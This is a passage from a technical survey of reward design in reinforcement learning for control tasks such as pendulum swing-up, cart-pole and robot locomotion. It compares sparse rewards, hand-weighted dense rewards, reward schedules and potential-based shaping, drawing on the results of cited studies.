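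*Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It reports that SimpleVLA-RL did poorly on a shirt-folding task and that its training was sometimes unstable. However, the paper promotes a rival method and attributes the failure to the lack of a constraint on how far the policy can move from its starting point, which is separate from the choice of reward.

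### When the success test is wrong

Critics object that agents can game sparse rewards too. Some thresholds are loose. Tang and colleagues used a cosine limit of 0.8, which accepts any pole within 37 degrees of upright. A pole spinning at a steady speed would be in that zone about a fifth of the time, compared with a sixth for the Control Suite's 30-degree zone. Tang and colleagues also counted any nonzero return as reaching the goal, so their result shows that the bonus got the pole into the zone but not that the pole stayed there.

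In the sliding task, Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a puck as successful if it was within 20 cm of the target at the end of the episode. The targets came from a square with sides of 60 cm. A policy that always sent the puck to the middle of the square would succeed about 35% of the time.

Other tests leave out something the designer cares about. Andrychowicz and colleagues put the pick-and-place target in the air so that the arm would have to grasp the box, since pushing would have been enough for a target on the table. Li and colleagues saw a trained policy push an object to its destination although the demonstrations had shown it being grasped. They call this "pushcut" and present it as a new strategy discovered through reinforcement learning. They are right if the object only has to arrive, and the case then supports leaving the method to the agent. But pushing would be reward hacking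 if the object were a full cup. The reward is 1 in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. A success reward also does nothing to discourage bang-bang control, which Seyde and colleagues note can damage a real robot.

The success detector can also be faulty, especially outside simulation, where software may have to judge success from camera images. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) asked vision-language models whether the second of two images was more likely to achieve a goal. Their reported accuracies on cart-pole were between 0.45 and 0.50, no better than guessing. A model that can't tell which pole is closer to upright is a poor candidate for detecting success, although that is a different task from comparing two images.

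False successes do the most damage early in training, when real ones are rare. Suppose a random policy swings the pendulum up once in 10,000 episodes and the detector wrongly reports success in 1 episode in 100. About 99% of the agent's first rewards would be for failures. If the errors are random, they only add noise. If they come from something the agent can reproduce, such as a camera angle that makes a low pole look upright, the agent will learn to reproduce it.

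Supporters of sparse rewards can answer that a shaped reward built on the same success test has all these faults plus those of its other terms. A single test is also easier to inspect and repair, as the target in the air shows. But repairing the test usually makes success harder to reach by chance, so the learner depends more on relabelling, demonstrations or an exploration bonus to find its first reward.

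## The case for dense, hand-weighted rewards

Robotics engineers usually write a dense reward, with a weighted term for each thing they care about, so that learning doesn't depend on the robot succeeding by accident. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (Zhang, Wang and Gao, 2026) describes the common reward for walking robots as a weighted sum of terms for pose, velocity, torque and smoothness.

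Dense rewards give the learner something to compare on every attempt, so training is usually faster. Penalties on torque and impact also let the designer ask for a motion that spares the motors, while a success test checks only whether the robot ends up standing. When the robot does something unwanted, the designer can look for the term that rewards the behaviour and change it, as Bora did when his humanoid crept forward on the command to stand still.

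### A reward for getting up

*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* includes a task that resembles swing-up on a real machine. A 23.5 kg robot bicycle with a jointed upper body starts upside down with its head on the ground and has to throw itself onto its wheels, a move called a kip-up. The designers trained it in Isaac Lab, a widely used robot simulator, with the reward below. A few of the paper's formulas lack the sign or exponential that their descriptions require, so the table follows the descriptions.

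| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Wheels on the ground and head off it | 5 |
| Head pressing hard on the ground | −3 |
| No forward speed, $e^{-\lvert v\rvert}$ | 2 |
| No turning, $e^{-\lvert\omega\rvert}$ | 2 |
| Frame upright | 1 |
| Head upright | 0.25 |
| Head joint and neck joint near zero | 1 each |
| Joints beyond their limits | −1 to −1.5 each, scaled by the excess |
| Sudden changes in steering, head and neck commands | −0.0001 each |
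| Sudden changes in the wheel command | −0.00000001 |
| Total joint torque | −0.0001 |
| Total joint speed | −0.0001 |

A robot that stands still earns about 12 per step. One that stays on its back earns 4 for not moving and up to 2 for straight joints, before deductions for its orientation and for resting on its head. Standing is clearly better, but the reward for lying still shows the usual weakness of adding terms together, which is that a robot can earn some of them while failing at the task.

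The penalties at the bottom of the table are tiny by comparison. A total torque of 100 N m subtracts 0.01 from the reward at each step, so it affects how the robot gets up more than whether it does. Even with these penalties, the kip-up was forceful, drawing about 4,600 watts, more than any other stunt the designers measured. On the physical robot, the sequence of getting up, driving and lying down again succeeded in every reported trial.

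The same robot learned to jump onto tables by riding up close and climbing with a snake-like motion rather than leaping from a distance. The designers credit their penalties on effort and hard impacts. This explanation is plausible but untested, because their follow-up tests varied the height and position of obstacles and never removed a penalty. The designers also say that specifying a flip through hand-weighted reward terms alone is often impractical, so for flips they rewarded the robot for following a reference motion.

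### A speed penalty on seven machines

With this many terms, a designer may keep some out of habit. Speed penalties are a likely example, since Gymnasium's pendulum and Xu and colleagues' cart-pole both have one even though a rod has to move fast to reach the top.

Zhang, Wang and Gao tested whether such penalties are needed at all. They trained seven simulated machines in Isaac Lab to reach a target and stay there, using a reward of the form

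$$r = r_0(q) - \beta\,e_v$$

where $q$ is the machine's configuration (its positions and angles), $r_0$ is highest at the target, and $e_v$ is a sum of squared speeds. For the cart-pole this is

$$r = 1 - 3(1-\cos\theta) - \beta\,(\dot x^2 + \dot\theta^2)$$

They varied $\beta$ from zero upward and trained five policies at each value with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which improves a policy in many small, limited steps.

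Their success measure included speed and was the same for every $\beta$. A cart-pole counted as successful only while its pole was within 0.15 rad (about 9 degrees) of upright and turning slower than 0.5 rad/s, with the cart moving slower than 0.5 m/s. They report the share of trials that ever met these conditions and the dwell, the longest unbroken stretch of success in each trial, averaged over trials.

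The table shows the results, with dashes for values that appear only in graphs. The Pendubot is a double pendulum with its motor at the fixed pivot, where the Acrobot has none. The Franka is a robot arm with seven joints.

| Machine | Success, $\beta=0$ | Dwell, $\beta=0$ | Dwell, largest $\beta$ | Dwell, $\beta=0$, speed hidden from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 8.13 s | 0 | – |
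| Pendubot | 0.973 | 7.00 s | – | 0.0002 s |
| Cart-pole | 1.00 | 7.81 s | – | 0.63 s |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 1.00 | 8.88 s | 0 | 0.017 s |
| Quadcopter | 0.894 | 10.09 s | – | 0 |
| Franka arm | 0.870 | 14.86 s | 1.46 s | 11.54 s |
| Humanoid | 0.997 | 6.74 s | 0.089 s | 5.28 s |

With no speed penalty, every machine learned to arrive, brake and stay. Small penalties mostly did little harm, but at the largest penalty the Acrobot and the double pendulum on a cart never succeeded. The training return would not have revealed the failures, because changing the penalty weight $\beta$ changes the scale of the return. For the quadcopter and the humanoid, returns stayed in a fairly narrow range even where the success rate fell sharply, since a policy can make up for missing the target by moving slowly.

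The habit of penalising speed comes from older methods that need it, such as trajectory optimisation, which uses a model of the machine to compute a single motion directly. Many of its solvers rely on the curvature of the cost, and without a speed term the cost can be flat in some directions, leaving no unique answer. When Zhang, Wang and Gao used such a solver on the Acrobot, the average dwell rose from 1.41 seconds without a speed penalty to more than 3 seconds with a moderate one. On the Pendubot, dwell rose from almost nothing without the penalty to 3.8 seconds at a $\beta$ of about 2, but very large penalties ruined the results on both systems.

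### How a policy learns to brake without a speed term

A small example from the paper shows why the reward needn't mention speed. An object has position $q$ and velocity $v$. At each step the position increases by $v$ and the velocity by the chosen push $a$, and the reward is $-q^2$. A push changes the velocity first, so it affects the position only two steps later, when the position will be

$$q + 2v + a$$

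The best push makes this zero, so $a = -q - 2v$. Applying the rule twice brings the object to rest at the target. The rule depends on velocity even though the reward doesn't, because velocity determines future positions.

PPO learns this through a second network called the critic, which estimates the value of each state. The policy is adjusted in proportion to each action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Since $r_0$ depends only on the present configuration, it is the same for every action and cancels out. This leaves

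$$A(q,v,a) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid a] - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid a']\right)$$

where $V$ is the value of the next state $s'$ and $\pi$ is the policy.

On the Gymnasium pendulum, a motor braking at full torque can stop a rod that crosses the top at up to about 1.5 rad/s. A faster rod gets past the 24-degree limit and falls. A reward based only on angle is the same for both rods at the top, but the slower rod's state has a much higher value. Braking has a positive advantage because it moves the rod toward higher-value states.

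This argument depends on a reward with a single peak at the target. The Control Suite's threshold reward is the same everywhere within 30 degrees of upright, so a rod can rock inside that zone without lowering the return. Under the cosine reward, any time spent away from upright lowers the return.

The policy needs to observe speed. Zhang, Wang and Gao prove that in a frictionless system, no policy that depends smoothly on position alone, with no memory, can make the machine settle at its target. A torque that depends only on position acts like an extra spring, which can change where the machine swings but cannot drain its energy as a brake does. Without access to speed, the double pendulum on a cart still passed through the success region in 99.5% of trials but stayed for only 0.017 seconds. The Franka arm and the humanoid were less affected because the arm's joint controllers and the humanoid's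 contact with the ground already supply some damping.

### Why capping the penalty helps

Designers often limit how large a reward term can get. To see why this works, Zhang, Wang and Gao set $\beta$ to 1 and capped the sum of squared speeds at 4. In the runs they examined closely, the Pendubot's dwell time rose from 0.018 to 5.72 seconds and the Franka's from 0.008 to 9.46 seconds. Both were still shorter than the dwell times with no speed penalty, which were 6.87 seconds for the Pendubot and 14.58 seconds for the Franka.

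Their explanation is that the critic learns by reducing its squared error, so a few very fast movements with enormous penalties can dominate its training. In the Pendubot runs without the cap, the largest return the critic had to predict averaged about 3 million in magnitude, and its mean squared error was 26.5 million. With the cap, these figures were about 1,150 and about 1,000. These diagnostics come from one training seed per setting.

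The cap also changes which behaviour is best, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A hanging Pendubot earns −11 per step before any speed penalty, and a balanced one earns 1. At the study's $\gamma$ of 0.99, getting up can therefore add at most 1,200 to the discounted return. If both joints turned at 4 rad/s during the swing-up, the uncapped penalty would be 32 per step and would cancel that gain in 47 steps. A Pendubot that needed longer would earn more by hanging still, however accurate its critic was. Under the cap, the discounted penalties can total at most 400.

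### When a small speed penalty is needed

The Franka arm shows where a speed penalty is useful. Fixing the hand's position and orientation takes six numbers, but the arm has seven joints, so the elbow can keep moving while the hand stays still. The reward in the main experiment prevented this by setting a target angle for every joint.

When Zhang, Wang and Gao rewarded only the position and orientation of the hand, with no speed penalty, the arm still brought its hand to the target, but its joints kept drifting and met the speed limit at only 8.8% of time steps, compared with 75.9% under the full target. Elbow movement left the hand's pose unchanged, so it did not affect present or future rewards, and the critic had no basis for rating stopping higher. A speed penalty of just 0.001 raised the share of time steps within the speed limit to 77.5% and the average dwell to 15.13 seconds.

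A designer can therefore fix the drift by completing the target or by adding a small penalty on speed. The study covers only PPO and simulated machines that must reach a target and stay there, so it provides little evidence about reward terms for tasks such as running.

### Changing the reward during training

A penalty that is desirable in the finished policy can hinder learning at the start, so some designers change the weights as training proceeds. In the kip-up reward, the penalties on torque, joint speed and sudden commands start at a trillionth and rise to the values in the table after 2,000 training iterations. For flips, several penalties start only after the robot has completed the whole reference motion for the first time. *Bicycle Acrobatics* reports no comparison with fixed weights.

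Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, provide one. They split the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, such as penalties on effort or jerky motion, and combine them as

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Training starts with $w=0$. When the task reward stops improving, $w$ rises gradually to its target value. The program stores the two parts separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old experience whenever $w$ changes.

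They compared this schedule with training on the full reward from the start, using two standard algorithms and three seeds. The schedule raised average success from 62.1% to 97.6% on four simulated manipulation tasks with a final $w$ of 0.25, and from 52.4% to 65.8% for a mobile robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The exact timing mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough for the robot to learn the task.

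Pendulum swing-up, one of their twelve Control Suite tasks, improved much less. At a final $w$ of 0.5, the average reward rose from 0.49 to 0.53 with one algorithm and from 0.49 to 0.56 with the other. The effort term as printed is never positive, but some tasks scored above 0.9, so the actual term probably included a constant of 1. If so, a pendulum that hangs still with its motor off scores 0.5. The ordinary policies would then probably have learned to do nothing, and the schedule would have produced a reliable swing-up in few runs, if any.

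A schedule can get a learner past a local optimum, but it cannot help if the final reward favours the wrong behaviour. On the manipulation tasks, success fell to nearly zero with or without the schedule when the final $w$ was 0.75. When Freitag and colleagues let the mobile robot's reward for reaching the goal shrink in the second stage, one algorithm earned more reward by pursuing the behaviour terms alone, so they kept the goal reward at full strength throughout. They also mention a study of truck driving by Pathare and colleagues, which found a three-stage schedule largely ineffective.

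Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, switched from dense to sparse rewards during training instead. Their simulated arm had to touch or lift a block whose position it estimated from a camera image, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. The dense reward used this estimate, so it was inaccurate too. After a set number of episodes, they replaced it with sparse rewards for completing the task or, in the lifting task, for touching, grasping and lifting the block.

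| Reward | Touching, camera aligned | Touching, camera turned 10° | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 95% | 33% | 60% |
| Dense throughout | 100% | – | 65% |
| Dense, then sparse | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The comparison somewhat favours the schedule, because its second stage used accurate information about success that the dense reward lacked. But the sparse reward had the same information from the start and did much worse, so the early guidance clearly mattered. Using the dense reward first also helps limit reward hacking, because once it is removed, the agent can no longer earn reward by exploiting its errors. In Freitag and colleagues' schedule, any fault in the weighted sum continues to affect training until the end.

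### How designers choose the weights

Critics of hand-weighted rewards worry less about any single term than about how people arrive at the formula. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten papers that use reinforcement learning for driving. For eight of the papers, the researchers explained how they had designed the reward, and the process was much the same each time. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, and adjusted the weights or terms until they liked the result.

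Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. Knox and colleagues obtained the missing details for the other nine by correspondence. Without these details, a reader can't work out which behaviour the reward favours, because the discount factor or the episode length can determine whether an agent benefits from looping or leaving the track. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with missing details also tend to have worse rewards, but they had not tested this.

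In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions meant to resemble their usual work, and found evidence that the experts overfit their rewards to the training setup they were using. Suppose a designer gives the pendulum a bonus for every upswing that is large enough to make spinning score higher than balancing. If the learning algorithm happens to find balancing first and sticks with it, the designer sees a good policy and keeps the reward, but a different algorithm may learn to spin.

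Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each state and action separately, by how good it is compared with others. But the algorithm maximises total reward over time. A reward for being close to the goal and a bonus for reaching it can each look sensible, but together they can make staying near the goal forever the best policy.

Practitioners can reply that they deliver a policy rather than a reward, so if the policy passes its tests on the robot, it hardly matters that another algorithm would have exploited the reward formula. Rewards that match the true measure of success are also often a worse choice. Booth and colleagues agree that they tend to be sparse and can be hard to learn from.

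This reply is convincing when the designer has tested a single robot thoroughly. It is weaker when people reuse a reward, as Bora did when he copied settings that left his humanoid's waist twisted. Retraining with a better algorithm or a longer time limit carries the same risk, so the designer has to repeat the tests each time.

The choice of test scenes also matters. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes driving scenes likely to expose faults in a reward, so that the designer can correct it. Over six sets of starting scenes, this led to better rewards than choosing scenes at random or picking those that seemed hardest. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. The experiment simulated designers from a known correct reward, and real designers may correct faults less consistently.

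*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a check for designers who tend to judge a reward one step at a time. A person ranks whole patterns of behaviour, and the method measures how closely the reward's ranking agrees. For the pendulum, the designer might rank balancing above spinning and spinning above hanging, then check whether the returns follow the same order before training anything. The measure is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences, and it can't flag a behaviour left out of the ranking.

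## The case for shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping has a guarantee that covers every policy, whereas ranking behaviours by hand protects a designer only against the behaviours on the list. The designer writes a task reward, which can be sparse, and puts all the guidance into a separate term of a particular form. The designer can guess at what guidance will help, because a bad guess may waste training time but cannot change which policy is best.

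### The theorem

The designer first chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives each state a number, such as its height or its closeness to a goal. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

with the same $\gamma$ that the learner uses. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

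To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the episode never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. The shaped return is then the original return minus the potential of the start state. The start state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

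Ng and colleagues also proved that for any shaping term without this form, there is some environment, with its own transition probabilities and task reward, where the term makes a wrong policy optimal. A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics or the task reward can therefore rely only on potential-based terms. But a term that is not potential-based may still be harmless in a particular environment. With the one-way bonus on Klassen's row of four positions, heading for the goal was still optimal at $\gamma = 0.99$, because the reward for reaching the goal was 100. If that reward had been 40, the same bonus would have made going back and forth optimal.

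A counterexample needs only three states. Let $E$ be the end of the episode, and take $\Phi(s) = -F(s,E)$ as the candidate potential. If it fails to reproduce the shaping term, then for some states $A$ and $B$, going from $A$ to $E$ through $B$ earns a different amount of shaping from going directly. Suppose the route through $B$ earns $\Delta$ more. Now let the task reward be $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and nothing for the route through $B$. The direct route is best for the task, but the route through $B$ earns $\Delta/2$ more once shaping is added.

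### Repairing the progress bonus

The pendulum's progress bonus added $w$ for each unit increase in $\cos\theta$ and subtracted nothing for a decrease, so with $w = 10$ the best policy was to spin. Potential-based shaping with $\Phi = w\cos\theta$ also penalizes the decrease. When $\gamma = 1$, a full turn gains $2w$ on the way up and loses $2w$ on the way down, for a total of zero. For any $w$, spinning at 8 rad/s then averages one sixth of a point per step, from passing through the 30-degree success zone, compared with 1 for balancing. That sixth remains because it comes from the task reward, and potential-based shaping preserves both the strengths and the faults of the task reward.

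When $\gamma$ is below 1, a full turn no longer sums to exactly zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 16-step turn that starts and ends at the bottom earns

$$(\gamma^{16}-1)\,\Phi = (0.85-1)(-w) \approx 0.15\,w$$

A rod that hangs still for 16 steps earns exactly the same, so turning has no advantage over waiting. If the rod starts out hanging, with no time limit and $w$ equal to 10, the shaping adds 10 to the return of every policy, whether the rod balances, spins or never moves.

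Individual steps can look wrong, though. The shaping term splits into two parts,

$$F = \left[\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

and the second part applies even when nothing moves. With a $w$ of 100, a hanging rod earns 1 per step from shaping. A balanced rod loses 1 per step, which cancels its task reward. Anyone reading the training log would see hanging earn 1 and balancing earn 0. Balancing still has the higher return, because the rod collects far more on the way up, but the learner has to connect that gain with the earlier swings. Adding a constant to the potential moves both numbers by the same amount, so hanging still appears to earn 1 more per step.

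Some designers drop $\gamma$ from the shaping term while the learner still discounts future rewards. The shaping reward becomes $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which equals the potential-based term plus $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$. This added term is an ordinary dense reward, one hundredth the size of the potential when $\gamma = 0.99$. It hardly matters when $w$ is 10, but when $w$ is 1,000 it would add up to 10 per step for height and far outweigh the task reward.

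Height is also a poor potential when the motor is weak, because the rod has to fall to gain speed, and each fall loses about as much shaping reward as the previous rise gained. A potential of $-k|E|$, where $E$ is the energy relative to upright and $k$ is a positive weight, fits the task better, because pushing with the motion raises it at once and a free swing downward leaves it unchanged. A dense energy reward could not distinguish balancing from swinging at the same energy, but with an energy potential, the task reward still determines which is better.

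### When the episode ends

The sum above leaves a final term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. If an episode can end in different states, the policy can influence this term, so the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

Suppose a cart-pole earns 1 per step while the pole is balanced and loses 100 for leaving the track. The potential is 250 with the pole upright and 0 with it hanging. At $\gamma = 0.99$, balancing from the moment the pole is up is worth about 100. If the potential stays at 250 after the cart leaves the track, driving off with the pole upright is worth $250 - 100 = 150$, so the best policy is to swing the pole up and leave. If the terminal potential is zero, the last step subtracts the 250 and leaving is worth −100.

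Papers differ on what the potential should be when a time limit cuts an episode short. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say that it must be zero there too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the ordinary potential and calculate that, after 324 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, the leftover term is at most 4% of the largest potential.

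The right potential for the final state depends on how the learner handles the time limit. If it treats the limit as a true ending, the potential should be zero. If it adds the estimated value of the final state, the ordinary potential is correct, because shaping has already lowered that value by $\Phi$. Episodes of the Gymnasium pendulum last 200 steps, so 13% of the final potential remains after discounting. With $\Phi = 10\cos\theta$, a learner that treated the limit as an ending but kept the ordinary potential would get 2.7 more discounted reward for finishing upright than for finishing at the bottom.

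### Shaping as a starting guess

Many algorithms learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial Q-values.

The proof compares two learners that receive the same experience. The first gets the shaping reward. The second gets only the task reward, but its Q-values start higher by $\Phi(s)$. In Q-learning, each update moves a Q-value by a fraction of an error, which for the first learner is

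$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The second learner's error has no shaping term, but its Q-values are $Q+\Phi$, so the error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\right]$$

The two expressions are equal, so both learners make the same update and the gap between their Q-values stays at $\Phi(s)$. This gap is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing Q-values behaves identically in both learners. Wiewiora notes that nearly all commonly used rules choose actions this way.

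A potential therefore acts as an initial guess that experience gradually overwrites, so a wrong potential does no permanent damage but can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when Q-values start too low. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values keep the growth polynomial.

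The same is roughly true of PPO, which adjusts its policy using errors from a critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping leaves every error unchanged if the critic's estimate changes from $V$ to $V-\Phi$. Any benefit must then come from the critic learning $V-\Phi$ more easily than $V$, or from something that breaks the exact equality, such as rescaling the rewards. The ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$, because the optimal shaped value is then zero in every state, which is close to what an untrained network typically outputs.

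### Changing potentials, advice and novelty

Müller and Kudenko credit Devlin and Kudenko with showing in 2012 that shaping preserves the optimal policy even if the potential changes during training, although it is no longer equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. The potentials still cancel in the sum if the program stores the potential it used on arriving in a state and subtracts that same number on leaving.

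Some advice is hard to express as a potential. "Push in the direction of motion" concerns an action and gives no value for a state. Harutyunyan and colleagues, whose grid agent got worse under a bonus for moving right or down, proposed learning a potential from such a bonus. A second value function trains on the negative of the bonus, and its estimates $\Phi(s,a)$ serve as a potential over states and actions. Once it has learned them accurately, the shaping term

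$$\gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

equals the original bonus on average.

However, the agent is then back to maximising the task reward plus the bonus. The potential $\Phi(s,a)$ lowers the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, so it can change which action looks best. To recover the best policy for the task, the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its Q-values whenever it chooses an action.

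Novelty bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen, which the current state usually doesn't record. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) instead define the potential on the agent's whole history, for example as a count of the distinct states visited so far. They prove that such shaping preserves the best learning algorithm, meaning the one that collects the most reward while it learns. They prove a further result for an ordinary agent looking for a good final policy, provided the potential is bounded and never decreases. Such a potential can rise noticeably only a limited number of times, after which the bonus cannot give any policy more than a negligible advantage.

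Lidayan and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, with PPO and ten training runs per condition. The task reward was −1 per step until the car reached the goal. A direct reward for distance from the valley floor helped the car explore at first, but the final policies avoided the goal to keep collecting the distance reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the goal but did not help learning. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car lost reward each time it rolled back, as a pendulum does under a height potential. A potential equal to the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over training, does not reduce the reward when the car rolls back. With this potential, the agents learned to reach the goal sooner.

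A simpler test used 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A potential based on the number of levers tried so far made the agent try more of them, and the agent still settled on the rewarded lever. A bonus for varied recent choices kept the agent switching between that lever and others, because it continued to receive the bonus for doing so.

### When shaping should speed learning

*Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) explains how shaping affects learning speed, which the invariance theorem does not cover. Shaping speeds up learning by shortening the reward horizon, the delay between taking an action and being able to judge its value accurately. The ideal shaping reward is how much better the new state is than the old one, which cuts the horizon to a single step. Laud reports that experiments on a grid world and a simulated two-legged walker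 agreed with the theory.

On the pendulum, a sparse reward might arrive 50 steps after the push that made it possible, but the energy potential changes immediately. At 3 rad/s, one step at full torque adds about 0.3 joules if the push is with the motion and removes about as much if it is against it, so the learner can compare the two pushes after a single step.

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) analyses a different use of the same kind of knowledge. Its algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, builds on a method that gives rarely tried actions an exploration bonus. It scales the bonus by a rough estimate of each state's value and caps the learned values at a multiple of that estimate, so the agent stops exploring states that cannot be worth much. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reports that this gave better theoretical bounds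 on how much experience learning requires and helped in mazes where agents tend to waste time in irrelevant areas. The invariance theorem does not cover this method, and if the estimate is far too low along the best route, the cap can keep the agent from finding that route.

Müller and Kudenko examine the very first updates. If all Q-values start at $Q_0$, an action's value rises after its first trial only when

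$$r + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0$$

With a task reward of −1 per step and initial Q-values ($Q_0$) of zero, shaping must add more than 1 to the reward for a step toward the goal, or the agent will become less likely to repeat it. Even with the ideal potential, $\Phi = V^*$, learning speed depends on $Q_0$. On a 25-by-25 grid, Q-learning with this potential converged quickly when $Q_0$ was 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when it was −1 or 1.

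Discounting adds another difficulty. For a positive potential, Müller and Kudenko show that a gain smaller than

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

produces a negative shaping reward. Take $\Phi = w(1+\cos\theta)$ on the pendulum. A rod 10 degrees from upright and rising at 1 rad/s loses $0.012w$ on that step, even though it is approaching the target.

Their remedy is to shift the potential by a constant, which adds the same amount $b$ to every reward except the last. Choosing $b = (1-\gamma)Q_0 - r$ cancels both the task reward and the effect of the initial values in the first comparison. The drawback is a large change to the last reward. With a task reward of −1, a $Q_0$ of zero and $\gamma = 0.95$, the potential has to drop by 20, which raises the reward on the last step of any episode by 20.

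In a grid world with a 250-step limit, only the matching shift reliably led to the optimal policy when the task reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. When the task reward was −1 per step, the matching shift gave mixed results over five runs. Some runs converged very quickly, but in others the agent kept returning to a place where the time limit had once ended an episode and given it the extra reward.

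### Tests with neural networks

Müller and Kudenko repeated the test with DQN, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, using ten runs per setting. On a cart-pole that starts upright, a potential based on the pole's angle sped up learning when the shift was zero or negative. With a positive shift, the agents barely learned to balance. On Mountain Car, with speed as the potential, agents solved the task reliably only with a shift of 0 or 1. A shift of 1, which cancels the task reward, worked best. All these shifts encode the same preferences between states, so the differences come from the learning process.

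Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared direct and potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained PPO ten times with each of three reward functions. The first had only the basic rewards for following commands and moving smoothly. The other two added terms for posture, height and joint angles, one directly and the other as potentials.

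The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and earned slightly more of the basic reward. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. It also distorted the task less. The direct version ran at a height of 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.60, while the potential-based version settled at 0.639.

When Jeon and colleagues varied each shaping weight from a tenth to ten times its chosen value, the potential-based version was much less sensitive than the direct version. This may be partly because its terms were small to begin with. They reward changes over a hundredth of a second, and their weights were 1, compared with 5, 2 and 1 for the direct terms. Jeon and colleagues also left $\gamma$ out of the shaping term, because including it made training unstable. At the learner's $\gamma$ of 0.99, leaving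 it out is equivalent to adding direct shaping with a weight of 0.01, so losing the exact guarantee probably mattered little.

Without shaping, the humanoid ran with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. Apart from that small leftover, a potential-based term cannot change which gait is optimal. Since the policies trained with potential-based shaping also earned more basic reward, the inward gait was probably a local optimum.

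Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava, seeing only a small area around itself. They trained PPO on each task with different rewards, with ten runs per condition and 160 in total, and preregistered the main comparisons. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles, which the training program calculated from a full map. A third condition rewarded straight-line progress without penalizing retreat.

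The table gives the average area under the success curve, where 1 would mean succeeding at every evaluation throughout training.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |

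None of the 20 runs with the one-way bonus learned the task, and the trained agents went in loops. Agents trained with the straight-line potential, which used the same distances, mostly learned it, which is strong evidence for penalizing lost progress. But the straight-line potential never clearly beat no shaping, and it was reliably worse on the wall task with the smaller view. The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task, where agents without shaping mostly failed because they never found the gap. This advantage was barely statistically significant with the larger view ($p = 0.0499$) but clearer with the smaller view.

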